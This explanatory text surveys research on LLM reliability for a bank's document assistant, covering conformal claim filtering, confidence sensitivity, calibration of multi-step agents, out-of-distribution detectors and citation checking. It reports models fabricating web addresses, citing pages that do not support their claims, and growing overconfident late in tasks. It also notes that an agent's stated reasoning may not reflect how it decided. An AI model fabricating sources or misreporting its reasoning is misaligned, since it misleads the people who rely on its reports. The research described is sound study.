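The guarantee also no longer holds when new cases stop being exchangeable with the old ones. After a shift such as the regulator's new rule on net assets, the calculation does not show that the 99 old cases are out of date, and detecting unfamiliar inputs is a separate task.

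### Removing claims from longer answers

A set of possible answers works when the answer is a percentage, but nobody can list every possible credit memo. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that shortens the answer instead. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a score. The software deletes the claims that score below a threshold and joins the rest into a new text. To set the threshold, people check every claim in a sample of answers. For each answer, the software finds the lowest threshold such that it and every higher threshold leave only true claims. It then applies the rank rule to those thresholds. For a new exchangeable question, the probability that all remaining claims are true is at least 1 − α.

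They tested this on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets and checked the claims by hand. Each claim's score was the number of times it reappeared in five further answers. For short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the method removed around half of the claims. For search-engine questions, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, the share rose by about as much, and the method removed only a tenth of the claims.

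Filtering out low-scored claims can remove information that matters to the reader. It removed a journalist's date of birth and award nominations from his biography, and it cut a list of four people named John Estes down to the blues musician. In the credit analyst's case, the filter might delete the sentence about the 90-day period, whether or not it was true, and the analyst wouldn't know that the model had written it. Marking low-scored claims instead of deleting them would give the same guarantee for the unmarked claims and let the analyst check the rest.

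Deleting claims is harder when an output contains reasoning, because one claim can depend on another. Deletion could leave a memo with the conclusion that a purchase breaches the limit but without the net asset value that the conclusion depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how much this inflates the method's scores when a model answers from reference texts. At strict targets, the filter left many answers empty. Chen and colleagues therefore propose reporting the share of non-empty answers and how often a filtered answer still contains enough information to settle the question. They gave the models references that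 contained the needed information, so failed searches would add to these problems.

They also deliberately broke the exchangeability condition. When the labeled claims came from GPT-4 but the new answers came from a smaller open model, the share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share fell far below the target. Adding enough false claims to the labeled sample restored the share, but also made the threshold so strict that many more answers ended up empty.

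### Scores when the wording changes

A confidence threshold works poorly if a trivial change in the prompt's wording moves an answer's score across it. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of computing confidence on 11 models, with 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets. They changed only the instruction, for instance from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and compared the scores of answers that kept the same meaning.

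Most scores changed little when the instructions changed. On two of the datasets, SciQ and PopQA, the average standard deviation across instructions was between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on the method. Variation of 0.01 is harmless, but variation of 0.11 could easily move an answer from 0.92 to below a threshold of 0.90. The experiment did not measure the effect of rewording the question itself, which might be larger. Scores that vary little can also be poorly calibrated. On PopQA, stated confidence varied by only 0.02, but its ECE was 0.61.

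The bigger weakness was that scores changed little even when the answer's meaning changed. Xia and colleagues drew ten answers per question and measured how much more the scores differed between the most common and the rarest meaning than among answers with the same meaning. For stated confidence, the difference was 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA, compared with 0.18 and 0.25 for P(True). It was zero for P(IK), a probe that uses only the question, although P(IK) ranked best overall when they combined all the measures.

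The usual measures can miss this. In a simulation, a score based only on how hard a question was, not on the answer, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. The bank could use such a score to choose which questions to review, but a limit of 10% and a limit of 15% would get the same confidence.

The sensitivity measure rises with any difference between scores, even if the wrong answer has the higher one. It also depends on how widely the scores spread. Platt scaling cut the sensitivity of sequence probability on SciQ from 0.17 to 0.04 while its AUROC stayed at 0.68, so part of the apparent insensitivity is probably because the scores were compressed into a narrower range.

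### Tasks with many steps

An AI agent may take many steps to finish a task, such as searching files, calling other programs and sending messages. If each of 20 steps has a 0.97 probability of being right and the steps are independent, the probability that all 20 are right is 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54. A supervisor who saw 0.97 beside every step might think the whole task was much more likely to be right than that.

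Steps are seldom independent, and Lin and colleagues use a coin to show why this matters. Suppose two steps both succeed if the coin lands heads. Each succeeds half the time, so a score of 0.5 is calibrated for each, and the product is 0.25. But both succeed together half the time. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the product is still 0.25, but they never both succeed. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ,

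P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If a run has 20 steps, each with a 0.97 probability of being correct, the probability that the whole run is correct could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.97. It is 0.40 if no run contains more than one error, and 0.97 if the errors all fall in the same runs. An exact calculation multiplies the probabilities that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, but separate step scores don't provide those probabilities.

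Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. They counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen an expert program's remaining plan. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49.0% chance that all 20 would be correct, but all 20 were correct in 62.2% of runs. The product was too low because errors tended to occur together.

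Multiplying a model's stated confidence scores can still give a result that is much too high, because overconfidence compounds. In chains of four unrelated questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. Only one of the four types of chain showed a measurable correlation between errors, and that correlation was weak and may be due to chance. Even in that type, overconfidence in single answers had about ten times the effect of the correlation.

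At every step, an agent can instead state the probability that the whole task will succeed. The table shows this probability minus the actual success rate, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. HotpotQA questions require several searches.

| Model and task | Tasks completed | Gap in early steps | Gap in late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +0.245 | +0.608 |
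| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four models were most overconfident late in the task, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 steps. An average over all steps hides this late overconfidence. For Qwen2.5-32B, a single correction fitted to all steps reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late calibration gaps almost unchanged.

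In ALFWorld, the number of steps taken so far predicted success better than the model's stated probability did. For Qwen3.5-9B, the AUROC was 0.755 for step count and 0.533 for stated probability. Failing runs tend to continue until the budget runs out, so a high step count suggests that a run is failing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the stated probability had an AUROC of 0.293, so it was usually higher in runs that failed. Recalibration brought that model's calibration error close to zero, but only by giving nearly every step the same score. On HotpotQA with Gemini, the stated probability ranked runs better than the step count did, so a bank would have to test both on its own tasks.

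Lin and colleagues also reviewed 120 papers and sorted them by the source of the uncertainty, the method of estimating it and the stage of the task. Besides ambiguous requests and missing knowledge, they list three sources that are specific to agents. The first is an unreliable tool, in which case the agent should repeat the query or check a second source. The second is an early error that has spread, which requires a new plan or a return to an earlier state. The third is a confident claim from another agent, which should be weighed against other evidence because agents with similar training can make the same mistake. Estimating uncertainty by sampling repeated outputs is poorly suited to multi-step agent tasks, because ten samples at each of 50 steps require 500 generations, and rerunning a task that sends an email would send it again.

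The timing of a review can matter more than the final score. In ALFWorld, the first error came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models stated an average confidence of about 0.85 in the faulty step. In roughly 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been, but it completed the task in no more than 10% of them, largely because the recovery had used up its steps. A reviewer who saw only the end result would usually have been too late to help.

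Some errors are also harder to undo than others, so using one confidence threshold for every step makes little sense. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. Suppose a person reviews a step when p < 1 − r/m, where p is the agent's calibrated confidence, r is the cost of a review and m is the cost of a mistake. If a review costs $10, a mistake that costs $5 to undo never justifies one. An email that would cost $1,000 if sent to the wrong person needs review whenever the agent's confidence is below 0.99.

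## Alerts for inputs unlike the training data

A review threshold of 0.99 protects the bank only while answers scored 0.99 are correct as often as they were among the answers the bank has checked. An out-of-distribution (OOD) alert indicates that an input differs from a reference set, such as the training data or the bank's own test questions, so its score may not be as reliable.

A model can be confident about an unfamiliar input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digits an average probability of 91%. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a classifier to name the surgical instrument in frames from gallbladder operations. When it chose "grasper", its average probability was 79% on familiar frames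 and 94% on frames from robotic kidney surgery on pigs.

A model can also be unsure about a familiar input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, were less certain about photographs that showed several objects, although these came from the same collection as the training data. The credit analyst's assistant could likewise be unsure about a prospectus that gives two different limits.

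Researchers distinguish two kinds of shift. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not which answers are right, as when a prospectus arrives as a poor scan. Semantic shift introduces inputs for which the model has no right answer, such as an airplane shown to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. Gutbrod and colleagues want medical detectors to catch covariate shift too, because hospitals often have too little data to make a model robust to it. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) warn that flagging covariate shift can cause many false alarms on inputs that a robust system would handle correctly.

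### Four detectors

Most detectors calculate one number for each input and compare it with a threshold. The four below were first used with classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes.

The oldest of them uses the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the class that the model chose:

s(x) = max_k p(k | x)

A low probability for the model's top answer triggers an alert. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this method's AUROC, which here is the chance that a familiar input gets a higher top probability than an unfamiliar one. The AUROC was 0.95 for a film review classifier when the unfamiliar inputs were product reviews. It was only 0.61 for a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* when the unfamiliar inputs were blog posts, and the tagger gave its chosen labels on those posts an average probability of 93%.

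The energy score uses information that the probabilities discard. A classifier's logits, the raw numbers behind its probabilities, might be 12, 5 and 4 for one input and 8, 1 and 0 for another. The top probability is 0.999 in both cases because only the differences between logits affect it. The energy score also depends on their size:

E(x) = −T ln Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

With T = 1, the energies are about −12 and −8, and the higher one suggests a less familiar input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real pair of images with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Training lowers the energy of the training examples, so a high energy can indicate an unfamiliar input. Some classes, however, get larger logits on all familiar inputs, whatever the evidence, so *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit first.

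The other two detectors use the model's representation of the input, h(x), which is the list of activations just before the final layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

D(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average representation of class c, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how representations spread around their class averages. The formula measures distance relative to that spread. If the representations have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, a displacement of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 0.25 in the second.

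Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that real representations do not follow the bell-shaped distribution that this method assumes. They scale every representation to length 1, u = h / ‖h‖, and use the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

r_k(x) = ‖u(x) − u₍k₎‖

With k = 50, for instance, an input is unfamiliar if even its fiftieth-closest neighbor is far away.

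| Detector | Reference data for the score | What the model must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | None | Class probabilities |
| Energy | None | Logits |
| Mahalanobis distance | Labeled training examples | Representations |
| Nearest neighbors | Stored representations of training examples | Representations |

All four methods also need familiar examples to set the threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to set it for the nearest-neighbor method. The developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate α, calculates the distance for each of n reference inputs, sorts the distances from smallest to largest and uses the one at rank n(1 − α) as the threshold. With 2,000 reference questions and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the 1,900th distance.

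This sets the false-alarm rate but not the share of OOD inputs the detector catches. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that nobody can measure that share in absolute terms, because no dataset represents everything a system was not built for. For a known risk, however, a simple rule can give a minimum. If half of the out-of-scope use of a driving system designed for Germany happens abroad, and a location check catches 99% of that, the check alone catches at least 49.5% of all out-of-scope use. The bank could also check a document's fund type or language.

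### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose that 1% of the bank's questions are OOD and that a detector catches 95% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 10,000 questions, 100 are OOD and the detector catches 95. It also raises 495 alerts on the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 590 alerts, or 16%, are right. In general, with π for the share of OOD inputs, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

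P(OOD | alert) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For half of the alerts to be correct, the bank would need a false-alarm rate just below 1%. If 10% of its questions were OOD, 68% of the alerts would be correct with the same detector. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are.

Whether answers with an alert are worth reviewing depends on how much less accurate the assistant is on OOD questions. Suppose it answers 90% of familiar questions correctly but only 40% of OOD ones. Answers with an alert are then right 82% of the time, and answers without one 90% of the time. If a review costs $10 and the bank has no other information, the alert affects which answers are worth reviewing only when a missed error costs between about $55 and $100. The bank would review nothing if errors cost less than that and everything if they cost more.

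### Results on medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on three medical classifiers, one each for brain scans, surgical instruments and cells in tissue samples. The table compares the four detectors' results in those tests with the results that Sun and colleagues got on small everyday photographs. The medical column covers only unfamiliar images that resemble the training images, such as tissue from a different type of cancer.

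| Detector | AUROC, everyday photographs | AUROC, medical images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.909 | 0.532 |
| Energy | 0.931 | 0.488 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.865 | 0.786 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.946 | 0.716 |

The Mahalanobis distance came last on the photographs and first on the medical images. Its error rate also varied widely between collections of unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs, it wrongly accepted 6% of the images from one collection and 84% from another. Good results on one kind of data are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a bank's documents.

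The best detector in the medical tests, which combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers, averaged 0.96. But it used examples that included OOD images to learn how to weight the layers, and Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the figure could mislead. The detector separated tissue almost perfectly when the species, scanner and laboratory had all changed, but did much worse when only the cell type differed, which suggests that it mostly detected changes in the images' appearance. Gutbrod and colleagues also tuned all the detectors on samples from the similar OOD datasets, an advantage that a hospital facing an unforeseen condition would not have.

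### What is unfamiliar to a language model

New inputs to a cat-and-dog classifier can be compared with its training images, but a language model has no such obvious reference set. It has learned from much of the public web, its developer usually does not publish the training data, and almost any question resembles something in that data. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications, because it is unclear which distribution to check an input against. A bank that wants these alerts therefore has to choose a reference distribution.

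The bank's own test data is probably the most useful set to compare new questions against. Software can turn each tested question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and use the nearest-neighbor method to measure how close a new question is to the tested ones. An alert then means that the bank has few checked answers to similar questions, so its corrected confidence scores may not apply. The alert matters more for a model trained to predict its own accuracy, because those predictions become less informative about correctness on questions unlike those it was trained on. The software should also embed the retrieved documents, because "What is the concentration limit?" reads the same for an ordinary fund and a very unusual one.

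An assistant might be unable to answer a question even if no alert appears. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes gaps in the training data from errors caused by a model's structure or training, such as failing to learn a traffic sign. A detector that measures distance from the training data would not necessarily detect errors caused by the model's structure or training.

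A second option is to flag topics that arose after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. If a document or event has a date, the system only needs to compare it with the cutoff. But many affected questions carry no date. If a fund changed its limit last month, a question about the limit looks the same as it did before the change. The model may also answer correctly about a new topic if retrieval gives it current documents.

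Unfamiliar names test a model's knowledge more directly. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. It found directions in the activations that indicate whether the model recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film. The directions came from a model before its chat training, but changing the activations along them affected whether the chat version refused to answer. These changes also disrupted later parts of the network that normally carry facts about the entity to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer.

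An alert based on these features would need access to the activations. It would also miss cases where a fund's name is familiar to the model but the fund's concentration limit is not. An unfamiliar name might be harmless if the assistant reads the prospectus, so the features seem better suited to questions that a model answers from memory.

The bank can use weekly alert counts to watch for drift, a gradual change in the questions it receives. Suppose the detector has a 5% false-alarm rate and the bank gets 1,000 questions a week. It should see about 50 alerts in a normal week, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a week with 80 alerts would be strong evidence of a change. If the detector catches 95% of OOD questions, that week most likely had about 33 of them, and around 40% of the alerts would be correct. The weekly count can therefore be reliable evidence of a change even though most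 individual alerts would be wrong. The calculation assumes that questions are independent, and one analyst who asks 40 similar questions in a day could produce the same count.

Flehmig and colleagues treat drift as a sequence of out-of-distribution inputs, but admit that this may miss concept drift, in which the right answers change over time. For example, the regulator's new rule on net assets changes the right answers without changing the questions, so the bank also has to keep checking a sample of answers.

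Out-of-distribution detection has been tested less extensively on language models than on images. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a study of the LLaMA models in which fine-tuning on familiar data could improve detection. Li and colleagues tested BART, an older and much smaller language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, detectors based on the model's uncertainty accepted more than 95% of the pairs from one unfamiliar dataset and more than 92% from another. They therefore worked no better than chance on the first dataset and hardly better on the second. The first dataset poses the same task with different sentences, so the model may have judged many of those pairs correctly.

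### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that such failures have no simple fix. A detector based on representations measures whether an input has unusual features, and one based on probabilities or logits measures whether the model is unsure which label to choose. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. The researchers trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed features that separate dogs from cats, so its representations of the two were nearly the same, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

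To estimate the best possible result, researchers trained a simple linear classifier on representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with representations from a very large image model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect on a hard test. A linear classifier only approximates the best possible method, but the actual detectors did worse. Irrelevant features caused part of the gap. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the features that helped to detect one unfamiliar dataset made it harder to detect others.

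A more accurate model of the familiar data does not necessarily improve detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers centered on 0 and OOD inputs are numbers centered on 2, with the same spread. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same probability density, so an alert based on that density treats them alike, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD. The right score is the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), where p(x) is the density of familiar inputs, but computing the numerator requires some knowledge of the OOD inputs.

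Developers can supply such knowledge by training with examples of OOD inputs. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the best possible energy detector trained this way is equivalent to a classifier that separates the familiar data from those examples. That answers the question Li and colleagues pose, but only for OOD inputs like the examples. In one of their experiments, a classifier for keyboards and porcupines learned an extra "other" class from cups and skyscrapers. It recognized bottles and cans as "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice. Another classifier, trained to be unsure about OOD examples, lost more than ten points of accuracy on altered versions of familiar images.

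Some poor results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that counted one of the model's training classes as out-of-distribution. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as complementary to the critique by Li and colleagues, not as a rebuttal.

A different objection is that the bank needs to know whether an answer is wrong, and an unfamiliar input is only a rough guide to that. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right,

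D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. An ideal monitor would raise an alert for every input outside this set and for no others. The set changes with each new version of the model, so the monitor would have to change too. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) also found OOD detectors poorly suited to catching a model's errors.

Evidence from a working hospital system supports this objection. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) examines software that outlines the liver on CT scans. Three medical readers judged the outlines, and those that needed major edits counted as failures. The software combines five models trained on different parts of the data, so the researchers could also measure how well the five outlines matched, by volume or by surface.

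| Signal | AUROC for failures, 400 internal scans | AUROC for failures, 100 external scans |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Agreement between outlines, by volume | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Agreement between outlines, by surface | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Agreement between models worked far better than the two standard detectors. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 13 failures among the internal scans and five among the external ones. The study did not test the Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbors. Low base rates were a problem here too. Surface agreement caught all 13 internal failures but also raised about 46 false alarms, so about 22% of its alerts were correct. Setting its threshold required 400 other scans, on which a radiologist had identified 52 failures.

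OOD alerts are still useful despite these results. A failure detector needs checked examples, and its record may not carry over to a new kind of input. An OOD alert can show when that is likely. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a compromise for aircraft, which is to reject a prediction if the internal features it normally depends on are missing, even when the image looks ordinary and the output is confident.

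### Alerts for AI agents

An alert alone does not show whether anything has gone wrong, so Flehmig and colleagues propose adding a transparency monitor to AI agents. Each stream of data, such as images or sensor readings, has its own OOD detector. When a detector raises an alert, the monitor collects information about how the agent is handling the input. A person reads the alert and this information, then decides whether to let the agent continue, interrupt it or switch to a cautious fallback.

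In one example, an agent watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen. A detector flags an unfamiliar pressure reading. The agent's written reasoning shows that it has recognized a possible early sign of a leak and taken a cautious action, so the operator lets it continue.

The example assumes that the written reasoning is accurate. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision. If the agent had misread a broken sensor, its account might have been just as reassuring. The proposal has not been tested extensively, and Flehmig and colleagues limit it to decisions that can wait for a person. More streams also mean more false alarms. If ten independent detectors each had a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would raise a false alarm about 40% of the time when every input was normal.

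A less disruptive response may suit such unreliable alerts better. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that switch to read-only mode or ask for human approval after an OOD alert. In read-only mode, the bank's agent could keep searching prospectuses but could not send an email or change a record. False alarms would then cause only short delays, so the bank could tolerate many more of them.

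## Whether a cited source exists, supports the claim and shaped the answer

An alert about an unusual question can't show whether the answer agrees with the bank's documents. A source record lets the analyst check this, but the record can be wrong. The cited source may not exist, may not support the claim, or may support the claim without having shaped the answer.

### How software builds a source record

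A source record usually begins with retrieval. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used a typical setup in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, splitting Wikipedia pages into passages of 100 tokens. For each question, a keyword search called BM25, which favors passages containing the question's rarer words, picked 30 passages. A second model reordered them, and the top five went to the language model with the question. If the bank's search misses the prospectus supplement at this stage, the model won't have it to cite.

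In some systems, the model writes the citations itself, generating a marker such as "[2]" like any other text, and software then looks up the passage with that number. Other systems let the model finish an answer without citations, then search for passages that match each sentence. Wallat and colleagues point out that citations added this way can't reflect how the model reached its answer, since the answer already existed. They can still lead a reader to good evidence.

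Some interfaces locate a cited passage more precisely than by passage number. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Citations API, which gives developers the exact character position of each cited passage. For the credit analyst, the citation might point to characters 118,204 to 118,310 of the prospectus, so software could highlight the sentence for her.

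Even when a citation points to a precise range of text, that text may not support the claim. A short extract can also mislead, as "at most 10% of net assets" would if it left out "except for government bonds". Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* that 3.8% of the extracts in one research system and 6.4% in another lacked necessary context.

### Links to pages that never existed

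When a system cites a fixed collection of documents, software can reject any citation marker that doesn't match a retrieved passage. Web addresses are harder to control because a model can write one without visiting the page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens. They first took existing reports answering 100 research questions from ten commercial systems: two deep research agents, which search many times and write a long report, and eight models with ordinary web search. They then put 2,177 expert-written questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected 168,021 addresses.

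Software requested every address and, if a page did not load, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A dead address counted as stale if the archive had a copy, because the page had once existed, and as fabricated if it did not. Errors that usually mean a site is blocking automated visitors did not count as failures.

| System | Addresses | Dead | Of all addresses, fabricated | Of all addresses, stale |
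|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Across all ten systems, 3% to 13% of addresses were fabricated. The paper's abstract gives 53,090 addresses for this part, but the ten systems' counts add up to 23,269, so the larger figure may include systems left out of the analysis.

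For GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models, none of the dead links had an archived copy. This suggests that the models made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results, although Rao and colleagues could not inspect the products to confirm it. The two deep research agents together fabricated 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the search models. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects Gemini, which supplied almost three quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

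The figures also depend on what the archive has saved. If it never saved a real page that later disappeared, that page would count as fabricated and make the rate too high, although Rao and colleagues describe the figures as lower bounds. On the expert questions, 8.2% of addresses were dead. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare.

A short program called urlhealth runs the same two checks while the model is generating its answer, so the model can replace a bad link and check again. On 435 of the expert questions, this cut the share of dead links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, 7.5% of links were still dead because it kept generating links that the program had already rejected.

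The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because of paywalls or blocked visits. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead, so the true dead-link rates after correction are probably one or two percentage points higher. The experiment also measured only whether links worked, and a model that swaps a dead address for a live one may still cite a page that doesn't support the claim.

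### Working links with unsupported claims

To test directly whether cited sources support claims, Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models a web search tool and had them write cited reports on questions from a set of 130. A program paired each sentence with its citations, and applied a citation at the end of a passage to the earlier uncited sentences as well. Software then fetched each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. Claims that the page contradicted or did not mention counted as unsupported, as did uncertain cases.

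| Model | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who opened a link and skimmed the page would usually see nothing wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the newer Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.2 beat the newer GPT-5.4. The three open models produced a cited report for at most 40% of the questions.

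The sample may be smaller than 130 questions per model, because some published success rates, such as 16.7% and 83.3%, are impossible with 130 questions but possible with 30.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as a web search. The table shows the share of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
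|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The share of relevant pages stayed above 92% at every depth, but the models reported what the pages said less accurately. Onweller and colleagues attribute this decline in accuracy to information overload. A longer search may also lead a model to write more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

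The number of claims at each depth may be small. At 70 calls, Claude Opus 4.6's figures of 97.9% for relevance and 61.7% for support could come from as few as 47 claims, which would give the support figure a margin of about 14 points either way. GPT-5.4's fall is probably too large to be due to chance, but this is less certain for Claude's.

How much of each source the model reads could also affect how often its sources support its claims. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026), a model with four billion parameters wrote cited briefs on 63 research topics. The papers supported 45% of its cited claims when it saw 400 characters of each paper found by the search, and 58% when it saw 1,500. Giving the model the right papers instead of the search results made no difference at 1,500 characters.

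The search also limited the briefs. The model cited only about 40% of the papers it should have, however much of each paper it read. An agent fitting 150 results into limited space may read less of each, which would help explain the fall with search depth. However, Chaganti did not test large models.

### Why another benchmark reports 78% to 94%

Citation accuracy looks much better on *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), where it ranges from 78% to 94% across systems, according to Rao and colleagues. The difference from Onweller and colleagues' results is surprising because some of their questions come from the same benchmark.

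The task is part of the explanation. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes the benchmark as 100 PhD-level research tasks. Onweller and colleagues added questions from BrowseComp, a test of whether agents can find obscure facts. They also ran every model in their own research agent, with citation instructions and a minimum amount of searching, so the results may differ from those of finished products.

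The judges also worked from different material. For the relevance check, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, usually less than a thousand words, and they give no separate cutoff for the factual support check. If they used the same cutoff there, a limit stated on page 41 of a prospectus would count as missing, and the 39% to 77% range would be too low.

The choice of which claims to count may matter most. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DREAM* that the benchmark checks claims paired with web addresses, so an uncited claim can't lower the score. Onweller and colleagues also tested uncited sentences against the next citation in the passage, including sentences that the citation may not have been meant to cover.

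Hirsch and colleagues reported that Nvidia's research system AI-Q had a citation precision of 87.6% and a citation recall of 64.5% on 50 tasks from the benchmark. Precision is the share of citations that are correct. Recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources cited for them. The choice of measure therefore changes the system's score by 23 points. Precision matters more to an analyst who follows a single link, and recall matters more to one who wants to know how much of a report has evidence behind it.

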